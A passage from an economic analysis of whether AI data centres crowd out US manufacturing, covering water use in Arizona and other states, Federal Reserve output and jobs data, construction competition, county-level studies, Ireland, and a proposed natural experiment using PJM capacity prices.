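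Newer chips may weaken the trade-off because they tolerate warmer liquid. If the liquid can enter the racks at 45°C, outside air of up to 40°C can cool it without a chiller or evaporation. ITIF reports that Nvidia's Rubin systems can run this way. Phoenix often gets hotter than 40°C in summer, so a data centre there would still need chillers on some afternoons. Combining wet and dry cooling can also save water. In a two-year trial at a US government laboratory, a hybrid system cut a data centre's water use by about half without making it less energy-efficient.

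### Farms, chip plants and data centres around Phoenix

Central Arizona relies heavily on groundwater and the shrinking Colorado River. The table shows how much water farms, chip plants and data centres need there.

| User | Billions of gallons a year |
|---|---|
| Farms in the Phoenix area | 189 |
| Data centres in the Phoenix area, on site (projected) | 3.6 |
| Data centres in the Phoenix area, through electricity (projected) | 14.5 |
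| TSMC's chip plant, first phase | 1.7 |
| TSMC's chip plant, all three phases | 6.3 |

The figures for farms and data centres come from Phoenix New Times, and those for TSMC come from the company's environmental assessment, as reported by Water Politics. TSMC's figures exclude the savings it expects from a planned recycling system.

Farms have lost output mainly because of drought. Grist reports that many farmers have torn up cotton and alfalfa fields as the river and aquifers dried. In Pinal County, south of Phoenix, farmers began receiving about a third of their normal supply in early 2022, before the AI boom. Zetino reports in *Arizona farmers see booming tech industry as competition for water* that the Arizona Farm Bureau already saw technology companies as competitors for water. But the data centres' projected on-site water use is only 2 per cent of the area's farm use, too little to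 explain such losses. No chip plant there has publicly blamed a data centre for lost production.

Future growth could still take water from farming if cities or developers buy it. Arizona's attorney general wants a pause on approving data centres, partly because investors are trying to send groundwater from rural La Paz County to Phoenix, according to the Arizona Attorney General's Office. An acre of alfalfa in the desert needs roughly six acre-feet of water a year, so the typical data centre uses as much water as 23 acres of alfalfa. At that rate, all the on-site water projected for the Phoenix area's data centres would irrigate about 1,800 acres. A data centre could therefore get its water from part of a single farm, and the farmer might gain from the sale even though the farm would grow less food or cotton.

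In Arizona, Chandler's rules have limited data centres' water use since 2015, and Marana forbids its water department to supply them with drinking water, according to Water Agenda. Marana's council still approved land for a data centre in January 2026, Deseret News reports. Arizona operators are switching to air-cooled chillers, while chip plants need more water as their products become more advanced, according to *Water for Technology* (2026), a presentation at the University of Arizona. The switch leaves more water for chipmakers but increases data centres' demand for electricity, which chipmakers also need.

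### Shortages in Virginia, Georgia and Indiana

The clearest official warning that a data centre could hold back other employers comes from a Virginia county record cited by Han and colleagues. The data centre's water supply may grow from 2 million to 8 million gallons a day. The county expects this to leave less water for other places that depend on the same water authority, and says it "will impair economic and other development opportunities" there. The warning concerns future growth, and the county does not identify a factory that has lost output. The expansion may be delayed because the authority would first have to develop new sources.

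In Newton County, Georgia, meeting a proposed data centre's request for 6 million gallons of water a day could have used up the county's entire spare supply. "We just don't have the water," a representative of the water authority said. Gioino (2026) reports in *America's data centers are thirsty. Rural towns are paying the price* that a data centre development elsewhere in Georgia took public water without authorisation. Neither case is known to have reduced a factory's output, though a manufacturer looking for a site in Newton County would face the same limit.

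In Indiana, a project costing more than $1 billion, partly financed by the state, will bring 25 million gallons of water a day to an economic development district and expand wastewater treatment there. One data centre, apparently Meta's, is due to receive 8 million gallons a day of that by 2031 and may be unable to run at full capacity until then. The other 17 million could supply factories, so manufacturers in the district may end up with more water than they had before the data centre arrived. No manufacturer there has reported losing production because of the data centre.

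## What has happened to manufacturing so far

American factories produced 1.1 per cent more in September 2026 than a year earlier, according to the Federal Reserve's *Industrial Production and Capacity Utilization* (2026). Their output rose another 0.3 per cent in October, according to Times of Oman's *US industrial production declines 0.4 pc in October* (2026). Output might have grown faster without data centres, so this growth does not rule out deindustrialisation. But if expensive electricity were the main problem, the industries that use the most should be doing worst.

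### Output by industry

The table uses the Fed's figures. The columns for 2023 to 2025 compare each year's fourth quarter with the previous year's, so the last column overlaps slightly with the 2025 column.

| Change in output | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Year to September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All manufacturing | −0.3% | −1.5% | +1.3% | +1.1% |
| Chips, computers and communications equipment | +4.2% | +8.0% | +10.7% | +17.5% |
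| Machinery | −4.7% | −3.6% | +3.7% | +6.9% |
| Electrical equipment and appliances | +2.0% | −0.5% | −0.3% | +5.4% |
| Chemicals | +4.2% | +3.7% | +0.7% | −1.3% |
| Paper | −2.9% | +0.1% | −4.5% | −3.2% |
| Primary metals | −0.8% | −2.8% | +3.5% | +1.3% |
| Cement, glass and other mineral products | −2.5% | −3.7% | −1.1% | +2.2% |
| Petroleum and coal products | +4.6% | +1.4% | −1.4% | +0.9% |

Chips and computers, machinery, and electrical equipment together make up 13 per cent of manufacturing. Weighting each industry's growth by its share of the index shows that these three accounted for all of the growth in the latest year, while the output of the other 87 per cent was about the same as a year before. Data centres buy many of the three industries' products, including turbines and cooling equipment, but machinery also includes tractors and machine tools, so AI explains only part of the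 increase.

AI had even less to do with the growth in 2025, most of which came from aircraft and other transport equipment besides cars. Output of these rose by 20 per cent after a strike at Boeing had depressed it in late 2024.

The combined output of the energy-intensive industries (chemicals, paper, metals, mineral products and petroleum products) fell by about 0.5 per cent in the latest year. The rest of manufacturing, excluding the three fast-growing industries, grew by about 0.2 per cent. A gap this small is weak evidence of harm from expensive electricity, and it comes entirely from chemicals. Without them, the energy-intensive group grew by 0.4 per cent. Chemical plants also rely on gas, and its price may matter more to them than that of electricity. Metал output rose, probably with help from import tariffs, even though the industry includes aluminium smelting, which uses a lot of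 electricity.

Any effect of electricity prices would be hard to see in these figures. Based on Wolverton and colleagues' estimate, the 7 per cent rise in US industrial power prices during 2025 would have reduced factory output by about 0.6 per cent, and data centres caused only part of that rise.

The figures are also uncertain. The Federal Reserve estimates chip output by dividing the value of production by a price index, so any error in measuring the fast-rising price of memory causes an error in the output estimate. The Federal Reserve (2026) also planned an annual revision for this autumn, which could change the figures for individual industries.

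### Factory jobs

Official figures show that manufacturing employment has risen this year, but Chinn (2026), in *A Manufacturing Employment Recovery?*, doubts how strong the recovery is. A separate count by the payroll company ADP has barely changed in eight months. Even the official figures show very little recovery among production workers. Employment hardly changed in any major industry in November, according to Newsroom America's *US Payrolls Essentially Unchanged in November, Jobless Rate Holds at 4.0%* (2026).

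Factory employment has been flat or slightly up in 2026, even though developers have been building data centres much faster than before and capacity charges in PJM have been higher than ever. Policy Tensor treated the loss of factory jobs since 2023 as a sign that compute was hurting manufacturing. If compute were the main cause, the losses should have accelerated in 2026.

### Competition for builders

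Spending on data-centre construction reached an annual rate of $105.2 billion in October 2026, 94 per cent more than a year earlier, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Data-Center Construction Spending Reaches Record Annualized $105.2 Billion* (2026). Obando's *Construction spending spiked on data centers in October, fell for manufacturing* (2026) reports that spending on factory construction fell that month.

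Total construction spending was 2.7 per cent lower in September than a year earlier, according to the U.S. Census Bureau. If October's figures for data centres also roughly hold for September, spending on everything else fell by about 5 per cent. Housing is the largest part of that other spending, so factories do not account for most of the fall.

Data centres may have taken builders away from other projects, or other customers may have ordered less. The chief economist of the Associated General Contractors of America told Obando that other projects were "being held back". The association also warned of scarce labour and rising costs for materials and borrowing in *Construction Spending Climbs in August From July but Trails Year-ago Level* (2026). But a month earlier it had described soft demand for most types of project in *Construction Spending Declines In July From June And A Year Earlier*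 (2026).

Contractors' order books support the second explanation. Their backlog, the work under contract but not yet done, shrank in October. *Construction backlog growth streak snapped in October* (Obando, 2026) quotes a trade economist who blamed this mostly on "worsening prospects" for the 88 per cent of contractors with no data-centre work. If a shortage of builders were the main problem, those contractors should have had more work than they could handle. But high building costs and interest rates can also discourage orders, so the shrinking backlog does not rule out some effect from data centres.

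Heavy industrial construction is an exception. Its backlog in October was the highest in 15 months, according to Contractor's *ABC Construction Backlog Falls to 8.1 Months in October* (2026). The backlog may have grown because companies are ordering more plants, or because contractors are short of staff and finishing existing ones more slowly.

### Goldman Sachs on crowding out

Goldman Sachs economists Jessica Rindels and David Mericle tried to measure how much the AI boom reduces other investment. They found clear competition for builders, according to Axios' *Quantifying the AI boom crowding-out effect*. Gross margins on data-centre construction are more than twice those on projects outside technology, which draws labour and equipment away from other work.

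Suppose a contractor would earn $5 million on a $50 million factory and $10 million on a data centre of the same price. The factory's owner would have to offer about $5 million more, or 10 per cent, to make the job equally attractive.

The effect through interest rates is much smaller. Rindels and Mericle estimate that borrowing by AI companies has raised other companies' borrowing costs by 0.05 percentage points. On a $100 million factory building financed over 30 years at 5 per cent, that adds about $37,000, or 0.6 per cent, to the yearly payments. In the earlier illustration of Krugman's argument, a rise of two percentage points added 24 per cent.

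Goldman's economists think the higher borrowing costs may have reduced non-AI investment by $10 billion, compared with about $600 billion of AI investment this year. Krugman and Harris may therefore be right about the mechanism but wrong about its present size. The estimate excludes projects that owners cancelled because they could not find a builder. It may also miss an indirect effect if AI spending has kept inflation up and the Fed has therefore held interest rates higher than it otherwise would have.

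### Tariffs, interest rates and factory subsidies

Manufacturing shrank in 2023 and 2024 and grew in 2025 and 2026. Data centres' demand for power and equipment was larger in the second period, so it is unlikely to have been the main cause of the earlier decline. High interest rates fit the timing better, since the Fed began raising rates in 2022. High rates are still holding back hiring, according to CBS News' *U.S. labor market unexpectedly shed 6,000 jobs in November* (2026).

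Tariffs probably cost an ordinary factory more than data centres do. At the average rate of 12.1 per cent on imports unrelated to AI, a factory that spends 10 per cent of its revenue on imported parts would pay about 1.2 per cent of its revenue in tariffs, though some of those tariffs are old. If the same factory spends 1 per cent of its revenue on electricity, a 15 per cent increase in its power bill costs it 0.15 per cent of revenue. Data centres probably cost an aluminium smelter, whose sales a tariff protects, more than tariffs do.

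Congress approved large subsidies for chip, battery and clean-energy plants in 2022. Spending on factory construction roughly tripled between 2021 and its peak in 2024, and some decline was likely once companies finished the subsidised plants, even without data centres. Data centres could still be one reason so few new projects have replaced those plants, given how many food manufacturers say their utility lacks the power for an expansion.

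Existing factories ran at 75.9 per cent of capacity in September, below their average of 78.2 per cent since 1972, according to the Federal Reserve. That suggests most of them are short of orders rather than electricity or workers. Higher costs can reduce orders, but so can weak demand.

### Counties with data centres

Comparing counties with and without data centres can remove much of the influence of tariffs and interest rates, which affect the whole country. Three recent studies make this comparison, but none reports what happened to manufacturing.

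Alvarez and colleagues followed about 3,100 counties from 1995 to 2020, so almost all of their evidence predates the AI boom. Developers choose places with good infrastructure and prospects, so a simple comparison of counties could mix the effects of those advantages with the effect of data centres. To address this, in the May 2026 version they used two older facts about each county to predict where data centres would grow: its distance from the main fibre-optic network and its share of the nation's college-educated city population in 1980. They combined these with the growth of data centres abroad, which no single American county could have influenced.

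A 2.7-fold increase in a county's data-centre revenue was associated with 3.9 per cent higher employment by 2020. Construction jobs rose most in the early years. The study also compared counties with and without a data centre, but these estimates are too large to believe. Having a data centre supposedly raised employment by about 19 per cent and house prices by 77 per cent of their 1995 level. Places with many educated residents in 1980 later prospered for other reasons, and the estimates probably include some of that success. When the economists compared only counties within the same state, the effects on total employment, construction jobs and electricity prices were no longer statistically significant.

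In their revised version, Alvarez and colleagues predict data-centre growth from terrain that made long fibre routes cheap to build and from the points where a data centre could connect to those routes, instead of from the 1980 population. Before data centres expanded, these features did not systematically predict how counties developed, which makes the new design more convincing. They still find gains in employment, the number of businesses and total wages, followed by higher electricity prices.

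Brookings' *New evidence on data center employment effects*, by Dany Bahar and Greg Wright, compares counties that got data centres with similar counties where developers announced projects and then cancelled them. A comparison with all other counties could mislead, because the counties developers chose were already growing faster. The paper uses records of about 1,500 data centres and 52 cancelled projects, with county employment data from 2003 to 2024.

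In the revised results, employment in data processing rose by 56 per cent over the decade after a county's first large data centre opened, and employment in telecommunications by 43 per cent. These industries are small, so this amounts to only 100 to 200 jobs in a typical county. So few jobs are unlikely to draw many workers from local factories after construction ends. However, the comparison with counties where projects were cancelled could hide some of the harm that data centres do. Developers may cancel a project because the local grid is full, in which case factories in that county would be short of power too.

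The third study compares counties where a first data centre opened with similar counties that had none. In *Data centers boost jobs 4% in cities*, a summary published in *Fortune*, Yue and Zeng (2026) report that local employment rose by 0.9 per cent in the first three years and by about 3.5 per cent in the longer term. Metropolitan counties gained most, while the effect in less populous counties was negligible.

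These results don't show that factories were unharmed, because total employment can rise while manufacturing shrinks. In a county with 100 jobs, ten of them in factories, total employment would rise by four if factories lost one job and other employers added five. Changes in manufacturing jobs should be easy to check, because Alvarez and colleagues took their figures on construction jobs from County Business Patterns, an official survey that also covers manufacturing.

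Yue and Zeng also estimate that retail electricity prices rose by about 5 per cent after a data centre opened. They could estimate this only for counties whose utility served a small enough area. Watten and colleagues, by contrast, found that data centres lowered household rates across whole states. The results may differ because small utilities have fewer customers to share the cost of new equipment. Yue and Zeng's summary is based on a paper called *The Local Economic Effects of Data Center Entry*, according to Georgia Tech, where both work.

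### Wages, house prices and the dollar

American wages show little sign of the increase that Corden and Neary's model predicts. Employers cut 6,000 jobs in November and wage growth was weak, according to PBS News' *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026).

The county studies report different results for wages, partly because they measure different things. Brookings reports no change. In the May version of their paper, Alvarez and colleagues find that the total wages residents reported on their tax returns rose by 5.9 per cent by 2020. The number of returns rose by the same percentage, so wages per return did not increase.

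Yue and Zeng estimate that wages rise by 5 per cent in the long term. If that is also a total, rather than a figure per worker, the 3.5 per cent rise in employment means that wages per worker rise by about 1.4 per cent. Labour accounts for about a quarter of manufacturers' revenue, so this would cost a factory 0.35 per cent of its revenue, more than twice as much as the 15 per cent increase in the power bill above. A small rise in local wages could therefore harm ordinary factories more than the rise in electricity prices.

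House prices are better evidence of a local spending effect. Bahar and Wright estimate an increase of 2 to 5 per cent, and Alvarez and colleagues also find a lasting rise. But prices could also rise because more people move to the county. Higher prices may eventually force employers to raise wages.

The other sign of Dutch disease would be a rise in the dollar's real exchange rate, which is its value adjusted for inflation in the United States and abroad. Estevão (2026), in *AI Can Lift Global Growth*, wrote in March that emerging markets were benefiting from a weaker dollar. Dutch disease usually strengthens the currency, so this is the opposite of the expected pattern, and it fits with the fact that Krugman did not find a surge of foreign investment. AI may still have kept the dollar from falling further, but showing that would require separating its effect from those of tariffs and interest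 rates.

### Productivity gains from AI

In the earlier example with growing power supply, AI had to cut an ordinary factory's other costs by only about 0.3 per cent to offset more expensive electricity. There is little evidence yet on whether factories have achieved this. According to Estevão, company surveys show many firms experimenting with AI but fewer using it at scale. He points out that electricity and information technology took decades to raise productivity across the economy, because firms also had to develop new skills and change how they were managed.

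The Fed's monthly production figures would be slow to show a productivity gain from AI. For industries that account for 44 per cent of industrial output, the Fed estimates production from production workers' hours and past ratios of output to hours. If AI allowed factories in one of these industries to make 5 per cent more in the same hours, the estimate would hardly change until more complete annual data arrived.

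A saving of 0.3 per cent would be hard to detect even in annual data. A company with many similar plants could measure it better by introducing AI at half of them, chosen at random, and comparing the cost per unit. This would also show whether AI saves money at smelters and other heavy users of electricity, which need much larger savings.

### Ireland

Ireland is the closest there is to a national test case, since data centres use more than a fifth of its metered electricity. Irish industrial output grew in the decade to 2024, though with large swings. This is weak evidence that data centres did no harm, because a few foreign-owned drug and chip companies dominate the total, and the statistics include some goods that contractors abroad make for them. Electricity is a small expense for drug companies, so their output would probably have grown even if power had become much scarcer.

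Food processors and cement works would make a better test, because they depend more on local costs. But Irish electricity also became much more expensive when gas prices soared in 2022, so researchers would have to separate that increase from the effect of data centres. Ireland also restricted new data centres, which limited the competition for power and makes the comparison harder.

### How to isolate the effect of compute

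The ninefold rise in PJM's capacity price in June 2025 offers a promising natural experiment. Factories across most of the region faced the increase, while factories in places without a capacity market had no such charge. Researchers could compare heavy and light users of electricity inside and outside PJM, before and after the increase. The figures in this table are invented.

| Change in output after June 2025 | Heavy users of electricity | Light users | Difference |
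|---|---|---|---|
| Inside PJM | −5% | −1% | −4 points |
| Outside PJM | −2% | 0% | −2 points |

Outside PJM, heavy electricity users did 2 points worse than light users, for reasons such as tariffs or interest rates. Inside PJM, the gap was 4 points. If those reasons applied equally there, the capacity price would have caused the other 2 points. PJM's market monitor attributes nearly half of recent capacity charges to data centres, so they would be responsible for about 1 point.

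The study would have to count a closed factory as producing nothing, instead of dropping it from the data as earlier research did. It would also have to allow for orders that move between regions. If a factory in Ohio loses 1 per cent of its output to a similar one in Georgia, the gap between them grows by 2 percentage points even though national output is unchanged. Plants that companies never build or restart would need separate study. Hawesville, for example, was already idle before the boom, so its sale to a data-centre developer would not show up as lost output.

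An effect of this size is hard to detect. If a typical factory's output varies by 20 per cent from year to year for unrelated reasons, researchers would need roughly 3,000 factories in each of the four groups to have a good chance of finding a 2-point difference. Only census records cover that many individual factories, and researchers usually have to wait years for them. Even with those records, this comparison would miss any harm from expensive memory or higher borrowing costs, as Policy Tensor's comparison of states does.
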